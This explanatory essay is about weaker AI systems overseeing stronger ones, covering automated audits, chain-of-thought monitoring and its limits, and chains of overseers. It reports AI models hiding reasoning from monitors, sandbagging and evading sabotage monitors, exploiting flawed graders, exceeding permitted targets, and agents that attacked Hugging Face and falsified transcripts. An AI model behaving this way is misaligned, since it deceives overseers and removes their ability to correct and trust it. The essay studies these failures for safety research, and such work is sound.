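For all ten faults, the top method also improved the result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on each one. Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair contest. The safety researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts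 and so benefited from luck.

The monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, the agent imitated a benchmark in its training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Another experiment, directly relevant to chains of overseers, had Claude Sonnet 5 try to make an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 safer. Opus 4.8 scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on an index of general ability, at 158 against 156. After about 60 hours, Sonnet's best method had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. A weaker model can thus close much of the safety gap in a slightly stronger one, at least for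 faults that an automated test can measure.

A model retrained against a test may stop showing the fault in the test but keep it elsewhere. Sheshadri and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by training models not to confess their faults. According to their summary, the document-trained models confessed in about 51 per cent of cases before the stronger training against confession and about 2 per cent afterwards, although they still had their faults. Anyone who measured only confessions would have concluded that the faults had been repaired. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by using unseen benchmarks and simulated conversations, but they did not test whether the repairs last through extensive further training on other tasks.

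Repairs that no benchmark can score are even harder to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when agents train against human review, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to notice. People already struggle to follow agents' alignment work. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled sets of proposed code changes. Researchers who read the logs often formed mistaken impressions.

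### Planted faults and natural ones

A planted fault is probably easier to find than one that develops on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow retraining like theirs changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a natural fault may be spread through much of it. Their auditor also had ten guesses and knew that all 56 models had a fault. Because no sound models were included, the experiment gives a miss rate but no false-alarm rate.

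In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless models included for comparison. That is encouraging, but an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

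In a real audit, nobody knows beforehand whether the model has a fault. Suppose that one model in five has a serious hidden fault and that an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58 per cent of faults, as the best tool in AuditBench did, a clean result reduces the probability of a fault from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. If it finds only 22 per cent, the average for the hardest models in AuditBench, the probability falls to about 16 per cent. If natural faults are harder to find than planted ones, a clean result would reduce the probability even less.

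Audits of commercial models have also found behaviour that nobody planted. Anthropic's agents noticed that Claude 4 models could drift into what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) draws on Anthropic's study of a Claude Sonnet model that could recognise when it was being tested. In that study, the simple method of adding a pattern to the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. These findings show that the tools can work on natural behaviour, but they don't provide a miss rate, because there is no complete list of such behaviour to check them against.

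The same gap limits automated repair. Chen and colleagues note that a fault may have no benchmark because it is new, or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. They suggest training a model on the histories of earlier systems to forecast which faults the next generation will have, so that people can build tests for them in advance.

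## A weaker model reads a stronger model's written reasoning

The reader who answered Armstrong also suggested recording the inner monologue of an AI based on the human brain. Nobody has built such an AI, but many of the strongest language models write something similar. These *reasoning models* produce a *chain of thought*, a text in which they work on a problem before they answer or act. Another language model, even a weaker one, can read this text without a transcoder or probe.

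In some experiments, a weaker model has read a stronger model's chain of thought, as a chain of overseers would require. AuditBench did not test this arrangement.

### Why long problems end up in writing

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, because it has a fixed number of layers and each layer can use only the output of the layers below it. Attention lets a layer draw on earlier positions in the text, but only on the output of their lower layers. The model can return a result from its top layer to the bottom only by writing a token and then reading it.

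Suppose a model has 60 layers and a calculation takes 500 steps, each depending on the one before. Even if every layer completed one step, the model would need nine passes through its layers and would have to write something down after each of the first eight. A real model would have to write much more, because a single token holds very little information.

Training also favours informative reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Developers train reasoning models with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. If the score depends on the final answer, training favours chains of thought that help the model reach it. If nothing penalises the content of the chain, the model has no incentive to leave out an incriminating step.

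These arguments don't apply to a task that the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 internally, then described a method it had not used. A chain of thought can also be a rationalisation, written to justify an answer the model has already computed.

### GPT-4o watches for cheating

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, to watch a stronger reasoning model for cheating on coding tasks. GPT-4o detected cheating better when it could read the model's chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the detection as highly reliable, and later researchers cite the OpenAI study as evidence that reading the chain of thought can work better than reading only the output.

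In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) gave a model simplified programming problems with two visible tests and one hidden test. The model could earn full marks by storing the answers to the visible tests instead of solving the problem. Anyone can see the stored answers in a ten-line program. In a change to thousands of lines of code, a shortcut may look like a clumsy attempt at a real solution, but what the model was trying to do may be written in its chain of thought.

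Developers can easily lose this advantage by using a monitor's verdicts to penalise bad thoughts during training, because the model can learn to stop writing those thoughts while continuing the bad behaviour. Similarly, the AuditBench models that researchers trained not to confess kept their faults.

### Hints that models used and did not mention

A monitor can also miss something because the model never wrote it down, even if training didn't discourage the model from writing it. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. *Unreliable narrators*, from the Canadian research institute Amii, cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers tested faithfulness by putting small hints into prompts.

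One such hint is a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (A). The researchers compared the model's answers with and without the hint. According to the summary in *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, models switched to the suggested option significantly more often than to other options, but often did not mention the hint in their chains of thought.

How often a model mentions such a cue varies widely. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, scored 81.7 per cent on the professor's hint, while Qwen 2.5 72B, a non-reasoning model, scored 43.9 per cent. Newer models are harder to test this way because they use the hints less. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 hardly used them in some settings, which made the company's existing tests less informative.

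The hint experiments show that it is a mistake to treat the chain of thought as an explanation, at least for an influence as simple as a professor's opinion. Many researchers still treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way of making a model interpretable. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

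### What a monitor needs from the text

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and behaviour of AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* that a monitor looking for dangerous plans doesn't need a complete explanation of the model's reasoning. It compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that a model uses for work it could not otherwise do. The scratchpad may omit many of the model's internal steps and still show the ones the model had to write down.

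METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes tests in which a model was given clues to questions it could not otherwise answer. When the model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the chain almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the clue was used. A model can use a professor's opinion as a clue without such reasoning, which may explain why the opinion often leaves no trace in the chain of thought.

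Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, turns this idea into an argument that a developer could use to show that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer would have to establish two things:

1. The model cannot cause the catastrophe without its chain of thought.
2. If it uses the chain of thought to work towards the catastrophe, a monitor will notice.

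The chain may then contain irrelevant reasoning, and the model may do harmless work without writing it down. Neither affects the argument.

The claim about what the model can do without writing is hard to test. If a test blocks only the chain of thought, the model can reason in its answer instead, which makes it look more capable without written reasoning than it is. A test may also underestimate the model if it doesn't allow meaningless filler tokens, because some models do better when these extra positions give them room to compute. The model might also do badly on purpose.

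Schulz expects people to do the monitoring when there are few cases, for example during testing before a model's release. Once millions of people use the model, trusted AI systems would have to do nearly all of the reading.

### When necessary reasoning still leaves something out

Schulz relies on a distinction that Emmons and colleagues drew in 2025 between text that a model needs for its computation and text that may only rationalise the answer. Emmons and colleagues argued that a chain of thought becomes monitorable when it is necessary. Bürger and colleagues show that this is too simple, because a model may need to write to solve a problem without needing to write about what the monitor is checking for. They distinguish four levels, which they illustrate with a model that diagnoses a patient and a monitor that checks whether the patient's age affected the diagnosis.

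| Level | What the model needs the text for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model could make the diagnosis without writing. |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model has to convert the laboratory values in writing, but can then allow for age in a single pass. |
| 2 | Processing the monitored factor | Age subtly affects the written working and cannot enter the answer separately. |
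| 3 | Several consecutive passes devoted mainly to that factor | The model has to work through the implications of age at some length. |

To measure what chains leave out, Bürger and colleagues compare the share of correct answers when a fact about the patient is present, *p*, with the share when it is absent, *q*. The fraction of correct answers that the fact must have influenced is at least

*R* = (*p* − *q*) / *p*

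If a model is right 50 per cent of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40 per cent when it doesn't, *R* is 20 per cent. The model should acknowledge the influence of sex in its chain of thought for at least that share of its correct answers. If it does so for only 1 per cent, it scores 0.01/0.20, or 0.05, where 1 is a pass. For level 1, the researchers counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of answering correctly without a chain of thought, so that no chain could be a rationalisation.

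Researchers tested four open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of correct answers that required a chain of thought, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24 per cent. The chains almost never mentioned either influence. The researchers also found failures at level 2.

The method can estimate only the minimum share of answers that a fact influenced, not which answers those were. It also assumes that any sizeable influence is important enough for the model to mention. There is nothing wrong with using a patient's sex in a diagnosis, but if a model that judges job applicants left a similar influence out of its written reasoning, the omission would hide a prejudice.

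The results are compatible with those of Emmons and colleagues, who found that monitoring was perfect or nearly perfect in experiments that were probably at level 3. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought will become monitorable if a model has to spend enough consecutive passes on the factor in question, unless something in its training or design makes the reasoning unreadable. If so, a monitor's failure to find a long and complicated plan is better evidence of absence than its failure to find bias.

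### What a reader of text can miss

Anwar and colleagues use information theory to set a limit on what any reader of a chain of thought can detect. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the chain of thought, *O* the output, and *Y* the property of the output that interests the monitor, such as whether a program cheats. They define the benefit of reading the chain, *δ*, as the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees *X* and *Z*, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees only *X*. They prove that

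0 ≤ *δ* ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*))

*I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the mutual information between the property *Y* and the chain of thought *Z*, given the prompt *X*. It measures how much the chain reduces a reader's uncertainty about *Y*. If the mutual information is zero, reading the chain can't help, however intelligent the monitor is.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs in response to similar prompts, and 50 of them cheat. In 30 of those cases the model mentions cheating, and in the other 20 its chain of thought looks exactly like one for an honest program. A monitor that reads the chains of thought can do no better than flag the 30 and pass the rest, because it can't distinguish the 20 hidden cheats from the 50 honest programs. It is right about 80 programs, whereas a monitor that saw only the prompts would be right about 50, so *δ* is 0.30. The mutual information is about 0.27, which makes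 the upper bound 0.74, so the formula limits the benefit but does not predict it.

A reader of the model's internal activity might be able to separate them. If *A* is that activity, then *I*(*Y*; *A* | *X*, *Z*) is the information it contains about cheating beyond what is in the prompt and the chain of thought. Someone who reads only the text can't get this information. But a linear probe could catch the 20 hidden cheats only if cheating produced a pattern that the probe had learned to recognise.

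The theory also explains how a necessary chain of thought can be useless to a monitor. The information that the chain contains about the output has two parts:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*)

The first term on the right covers the property the monitor is checking for, and the second covers everything else about the output. When a model needs its chain of thought, the total is above zero, but all of it may come from the second term.

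Real monitors also fail to use information that is present. Anwar and colleagues divide monitors' errors into two kinds. An *information gap* means the monitor can't correctly tell from the reasoning what the model will do. An *elicitation error* means the monitor would misjudge the output even if it knew the output, for example because a plausible excuse had misled it. The researchers expect elicitation errors to be more common with current models, which have little ability to hide meaning in innocent-looking text. Giving the monitor more computing time can reduce such errors.

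If a model did learn to write in a private code, the information gap would matter more. Only the model that wrote the text is guaranteed to have no gap. This is a problem for supervision by weaker systems, because the best reader of the code would be the stronger model being supervised, which is also the one people trust least.

Anwar and colleagues also propose a way to keep chains of thought informative during training. For each prompt, the model writes 16 chains, each followed by an answer. It earns a bonus based on the logarithm of the answer's probability after its own chain, minus the logarithm of that answer's average probability across all 16 chains. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 on average, the difference is log 4, or about 1.4. The bonus is zero if the answer is equally likely whichever of the 16 chains it follows.

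In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on a mathematics task whose scoring program wrongly accepted any negative number. Rewarding the model for both a high score and a clean report from the monitor taught it to exploit the flaw while writing reasoning that looked genuine. Adding a bonus for reasoning that is informative about the output in general reduced the exploitation and made the reasoning more transparent. That information may not include the property a particular monitor is looking for.

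### Longer reasoning and stronger monitors

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can predict a model's relevant behaviour from what the monitor is allowed to see. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced 13 tests of monitorability, covering 24 environments. In some tests, the prompt is changed, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor must judge whether the change affected the model's answer. In others, the monitor must identify the steps a model took to solve a problem that has only a few possible solutions, or judge whether the output has a property such as cheating.

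The main score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases that it passes. A monitor with a miss rate of 10 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent scores 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. One that never flags anything scores zero, however rare positive cases are. But because the score doesn't depend on how rare they are, it doesn't show what share of a monitor's flags would be correct in use.

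OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly. In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and outputs. Models that wrote longer chains were generally easier to monitor. Scores were very low, however, on a test of whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is trying to please the user.

OpenAI had many models monitor GPT-5 Thinking to study how the monitor's strength affects its performance. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, as did reasoning models with more time to think. The extra time helped more when the monitor could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions. A developer can therefore partly make up for a weak monitor by giving it more time to think, provided the model it watches writes its reasoning down. Because all the monitors watched the same model,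 these results don't show how a monitor's performance changes as the model it watches becomes stronger.

OpenAI also found two ways to give the monitor more text to read. The first is to replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can be almost as capable and much easier to monitor, but it costs more to run for the same result. OpenAI calls this extra cost a "monitorability tax". The second is to ask the model afterwards whether it did anything suspicious. Detection improves more when the monitor reads the chain of thought the model writes before replying than when it reads the reply alone.

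More capable models are not automatically easier to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models on different mixtures of problems. Monitorability improved most early in training, and the gains depended on the training data. When the researchers added exercises in following detailed instructions after general training, the peak monitorability score (g-mean²) rose from 0.42 to 0.57 for one model and from 0.54 to 0.64 for the other. The gains did not seem to come from answers depending more on the written reasoning. Monitorability was also lower on harder test problems, which suggests that difficulty alone does not make a model reveal all its reasoning.

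### GPT-6 Astra says less

OpenAI's December study of two large reinforcement learning runs found that neither had noticeably reduced monitorability. Earlier in 2026, in *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability*, the company still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but warned that this might not last. Its position changed with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

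The tests were a real case of a weaker model reading a stronger one, because GPT-5.6 Sol served as the monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two models' average scores according to what the monitor could see:

| What the monitor saw, besides the prompt | Astra's score compared with that of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long chains |
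| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline occurred because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, which often left out or weakened the evidence, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap largely closed in some tests but remained in others, including one that added a patient's opinion to a medical question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion, much as models in the hint experiments had failed to mention the professor.

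The models' wording also affected monitoring. In coding tasks that the model could complete only by breaking a rule, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about getting round the rule. This openness sometimes led the monitor to raise false alarms, because Sol's reasoning mentioned shortcuts that it had tried and then undone.

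Astra's higher score for actions alone was only partly good news. In two tests, its final answers acknowledged outside influences more often. But in another, it scored higher because it tried just as hard to hide a violation and was less successful.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to evade its monitors. The model deliberately underperformed without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. There are now more such tasks, because the system card reports that Astra can do much more than earlier models without any chain of thought. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way may have increased about tenfold.

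This weakens the argument from long problems. A limit on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning protects people only while dangerous tasks exceed that limit, and the limit is rising. Researchers would need to run new tests of Schulz's argument for every new model.

However, OpenAI reports that Astra is better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model has also become harder to monitor, because missed cases also lower the count. OpenAI bases its confidence on other tests as well, and notes that most of the worrying results came from instructing Astra to evade monitoring.

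A chain of thought can leave a model's motive unclear. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges and examined a group of runs in which it was likely to go beyond its permitted targets. Astra considered the limits of its task in every one of these runs, but still often broke them. It also frequently considered whether the environment was a simulation. A reader could see both thoughts but could not tell whether Astra would have obeyed the limits if it had believed the targets were real.

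### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

OpenAI tries to preserve monitorability by not showing the chain of thought to the automated graders that score a model during training. On its alignment blog, OpenAI says that it aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought and will keep reporting monitorability for new reasoning models. Monitors may still read the chains, but their verdicts should not become rewards or penalties, because the model could then learn to hide its thoughts.

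Astra's training suggests that this precaution is not enough. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did no significant direct grading of the chain of thought, yet Astra became much better at controlling what it wrote there, and this ability grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause, but has found that the change correlates with the increase in what Astra can do without written reasoning.

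A model's design could also reduce what it needs to write. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), safety researchers were alarmed by reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which send numbers through the same layers several times. This lets a model take more steps before it has to write a token. OpenAI is confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. The researchers worried mainly about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

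*Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do the job that developers now give it. OpenAI is less definite. It writes that if future generations of models showed similar declines, it would soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it will not accept a decline beyond some limit without new evidence that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but the system card does not specify the limit. OpenAI is also studying alternatives, including monitors that read internal activity.

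### Six days to read 70,000 messages

OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use inside the company, with a system that alerts people who can stop it. After a serious incident, someone also has to review the records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found and how they read the evidence.

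About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending a minute on each would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks, to read them. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts with complete chains of thought, many of them several million tokens long. A transcript of 2 million tokens contains roughly 1.5 million words, which would take about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person 65 years of full-time work.

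The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large groups of other agents. The agents searched for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to examine. OpenAI raised the agents' processing limit to 400 million tokens a minute and provided the computing for free, which was worth about $400,000.

The investigators checked the agents' work by hand where they could, but individual messages made little sense without a lot of context. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often difficult to follow and did not always emphasise the most important findings. The investigators write that they had to defer substantially to the agents. Like the users Armstrong had imagined, they were judging summaries, partly because the records were hard to understand and partly because there were far too many.

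Wijk and colleagues found several errors late. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents under investigation had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, always on a small scale, and the automated search for these entries missed some that the investigators already knew about.

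GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked another GPT-5.6 Sol agent to review the case, and it said the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents had approved that behaviour. The second agent repeated the first one's bias instead of correcting it, which could also happen in a chain of such monitors.

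An even more basic reason for caution was that about 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were themselves based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model doing the analysis. The investigators saw no specific instance of the model lying in its analysis, but they could not rule it out and were not confident they would have noticed. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have done a similar investigation by hand in the time available.

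## Armstrong's chain of AIs and its successors

The OpenAI investigators had one layer of AI readers between themselves and the transcripts. A chain of overseers would add more layers, each with a more capable system. The reader who answered Armstrong in 2012 described this arrangement in one sentence, but Armstrong had already written a paper about it in 2007. He announced the paper in March 2008 on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI.

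In his 2008 message *Chaining God*, Armstrong assumed that AI systems could improve themselves until they were far beyond human understanding. He called the system at the top a GodAI and conceded that the idea of limited humans guiding it seems ridiculous. His solution was for the AI itself and a chain of gradually lesser intelligences "stretching back down to us" to check its trustworthiness at each step. In the abstract of a talk, Armstrong described an incremental approach that would reduce the hard problem of building a friendly AI to "the somewhat easier problem of trust".

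The GodAI would work out the likely consequences of a moral system, and people would decide whether they found the result acceptable. Armstrong thought that people are hopeless at predicting such consequences but skilled at judging them. This division of work resembles the tool that Karnofsky later proposed. The objection that Armstrong raised in 2012 also applies, because people would be judging the GodAI's description of the consequences. The chain would have to make that description trustworthy.

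### Starting again from scratch

According to *AGI Chaining*, the Alignment Forum's wiki summary of Armstrong's paper, if any AGI in the chain claims that it or another AGI in the chain is untrustworthy, the chain gathers diagnostic information and the developers start again from scratch. They also start again if the chain passes its integrity checks but behaves in an untrustworthy way.

The rule is cautious, since one false alarm anywhere means discarding the whole chain. But each restart is another chance for a faulty chain to pass. Suppose 90 of every 100 chains have a hidden fault, and the checks catch nine in ten of these and never raise a false alarm. Then 9 faulty chains would pass along with the 10 sound ones, so nearly half of the chains that passed would be faulty. If only 10 in 100 had a fault, about 1 per cent of those that passed would be faulty. The diagnostic information therefore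 matters as much as the restart, because developers need it to make the next attempt better and not just more likely to pass.

Armstrong expected the chain to be slow and expensive. Each AGI could be only a limited improvement on its creator, because the creator has to understand it, and after every restart the developers would have to begin with a system that people can understand. He also thought the chain was unlikely to produce anywhere near the best possible future, because it would learn only from present human values.

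Armstrong listed several ways the chain could fail. It might refuse to let people shut it down, and they could then only negotiate and hope for the best. It might keep failing, or reach a level at which an AGI reports that the chain is holding it back too much. People would then have to accept that limit or an untrustworthy AGI. The worst case, described in the wiki as "we're probably doomed", is that the chain breaks without anyone noticing, since nothing would then trigger a restart.

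### Two designs for a chain

Earlier versions of the LessWrong wiki's *AGI Chaining* describe two designs. In the *hand-over design*, each AGI builds and vets an improved version of itself, which then takes over. In the *reporting design*, an AGI that has produced a successor stays at its own level so that it can keep communicating with the people or systems below it.

Suppose that A, B and C are three systems in order of increasing ability, and that C plans maintenance for a country's electricity grid.

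| | Hand-over design | Reporting design |
|---|---|---|
| Before C starts work | People check A, A checks B, and B checks C | The same |
| After C starts work | A and B have no further part | A and B stay in service |
| When C proposes a plan | People read C's own description of it | B examines the plan and reports to A, and A reports to people |
| If C starts to behave differently | People have to notice for themselves | B may notice and raise the alarm |
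| Effect on speed | C can act at once | C has to wait for the reports and for people's consent |

In the hand-over design, people inspect only A. Their trust in C depends on A being right about B and B being right about C. If A misses a fault in B, the faulty B inspects C, and it may have a reason to approve a successor with the same fault. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns of a similar "misalignment cycle", in which each generation of AI agents is more capable than the last and inherits the misalignment of the agents that built it.

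The reporting design gives people ongoing information, and a simple form of it is already in use. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, people at frontier AI companies review only a small part of what AI agents do, usually after layers of other agents have checked it. The weakness of this design is that people learn about C's plan only from A's report on B's report.

### How a warning gets lost

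Suppose that C wants to take a backup power line out of service for two days. B finds that this is safe as long as a certain transformer can carry the extra load, but it can't confirm C's estimate of that load. It tells A both things. A doesn't understand the grid well enough to see that the plan depends on the estimate, so it tells people that B considers the plan safe and that one minor figure is unconfirmed. A's report leaves out the condition and understates the doubt, even though neither A nor B intended to mislead anyone.

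Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that such errors build up unnoticed when agents supervise agents. An agent that succeeds by winning approval learns what its supervisor will accept, and checks its work against that instead of against the task. In a longer chain, every layer does this with the layer it reports to. Everyone who passes on a bare verdict such as "the plan is safe" also has to take it on trust, and learns nothing from it.

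Lumbroso's remedy is to record, with every important decision, the reason for it and the condition that would have changed it. In the grid example, B would record that the plan is safe because the transformer can carry the load, and that B would reject the plan if the load exceeded a stated limit. If A passed this record on unchanged, people could ask an engineer to measure the load instead of trusting A or B about it.

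An agent can invent a plausible reason for its decision, so Lumbroso also proposes a test. A second reader sees only the record and predicts how the decision would change if some detail of the task were different. The agent's model then makes the decision twice more, once with the original task and once with the changed one. If its choices don't match the prediction, the record needs investigating.

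The remedy is limited when people can't verify an AI's reasons themselves. Lumbroso once had AI systems build a mobile app for him in a programming language he didn't need to read. He could test whether the app did what he wanted. He could also read and question the reasons for the programming choices, but somebody else would have had to verify them. People at the bottom of a long chain would often be in the same position. Lumbroso presents such episodes as illustrations, not controlled evidence.

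### Eight players and eight notes

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured how much information is lost in a chain of notes. The experiment used 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one game, players have to work out how two dials, two buttons and four lamps are connected. A language model with no prior knowledge reached the goal in 0.6 per cent of attempts. After reading a note of at most 300 characters by the game's designer, the same model reached it in 95.8 per cent. The rules therefore fit into a short note, and the model can use them.

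Liu compared a single agent, which played eight times and remembered everything, with a chain of eight agents that played once each. Each agent in the chain received only a 300-character note from the one before. All six models learned less in the chain, losing 19 to 48 per cent of what they gained with a complete memory. After eight agents, the chain had progressed about as far as the single agent had after four attempts.

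Two variations on the chain helped to locate the loss:

- When each new agent received the complete record of earlier attempts, the chain did as well as the single agent. Changing agents therefore cost nothing.
- When the agents still played from 300-character notes, but whoever wrote a note could read the complete record first, the chain recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the games where the loss had been largest.

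Most of the damage therefore came from summarising summaries. Asking for evidence or prescribing a structured format made little difference, because an agent can't write down a rule that it hasn't yet worked out. A clue that means nothing in one attempt may reveal a rule when combined with a clue from another, but by then the agent has already left the first clue out of its notes.

This suggests that in the reporting design, A should read C's original records as well as B's report. But B is there because A can't understand C well enough alone. In Liu's chain, the same model played and wrote at every stage, so any agent could have understood the full record. The notes contained rules for winning, not warnings about another system, and no agent had anything to hide. A real chain of overseers could lose more information than these agents did.

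Information also has to travel from people up to the strongest system. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an agent that was told not to change or delete any email until its user had confirmed a list. After a summary left out this restriction, the agent deleted three messages. The case shows that one omission can cause harm, but not how often summaries omit restrictions.

### Making the overseer the stronger party

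In Armstrong's chain, the weaker system always does the checking. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, proposed a method called *iterated amplification*, which makes the overseer stronger than the system it checks by giving a person many copies of an AI they already trust.

1. A person trains a first assistant that is less capable than people are, and checks its work directly.
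2. To answer a harder question, the person splits it into parts, gives each part to a copy of the assistant, and combines the answers. This is the amplification step.
3. Developers train a new assistant to give the answers that the whole team would give, but alone and much faster. This is called *distillation*, and the team supervises it.
4. The new assistant replaces the old one, and the process repeats.

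If *P* is the person and *A*<sub>n</sub> the assistant after *n* rounds, then *A*<sub>n+1</sub> = Distil(Amplify(*P*, *A*<sub>n</sub>)).

Suppose the first assistant can check 10 pages of a technical report for mistakes. A person with 100 copies could check 1,000 pages. If distillation worked perfectly, the second assistant could check 1,000 pages alone, and 100 copies of it could check 100,000. But some mistakes can't be found by checking each part separately. If page 12 contradicts page 870, each page may look fine to the copy that reads it, and the person has to think of asking a copy to compare them. Copies of the same assistant also miss the same kinds of mistakes, so adding more copies doesn't help catch them.

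The overseer may also lack a particular piece of knowledge, even if it is more capable in general. In Christiano's example, an AI learning to make original art might copy a painting that the overseer has never seen. The overseer would praise the copy, however good its judgement of art. Christiano called the task of giving an overseer the system's relevant knowledge *informed oversight*. Without it, the system also has no incentive to use its knowledge to benefit people in ways the overseer can't appreciate.

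Christiano considered rewarding the system with the overseer's rating of its action plus a bonus for an informative explanation. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out a problem that arises when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose the copied painting is rated 9 without an explanation but only 2 if the system admits to copying it, and the admission earns a bonus of 3. The system gets 9 points for staying silent and 5 for admitting it, so training favours silence. A bonus above 7 would reverse this, but might also lead the system to choose actions because they are easy to explain.

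Christiano compared amplification to AlphaGo, a Go program that preceded AlphaZero. AlphaGo's search chooses better moves than its neural network could alone, and the network then learns to predict the search's results, which makes the next search stronger. According to a critique published by MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), a precise formal measure of success at the end of the search keeps AlphaGo on course. A game of Go has a definite winner, but when a team of assistants answers a question about policy or ethics, no such score exists to correct a mistake that the team passes on to its successor.

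### Helpers for judging a novel

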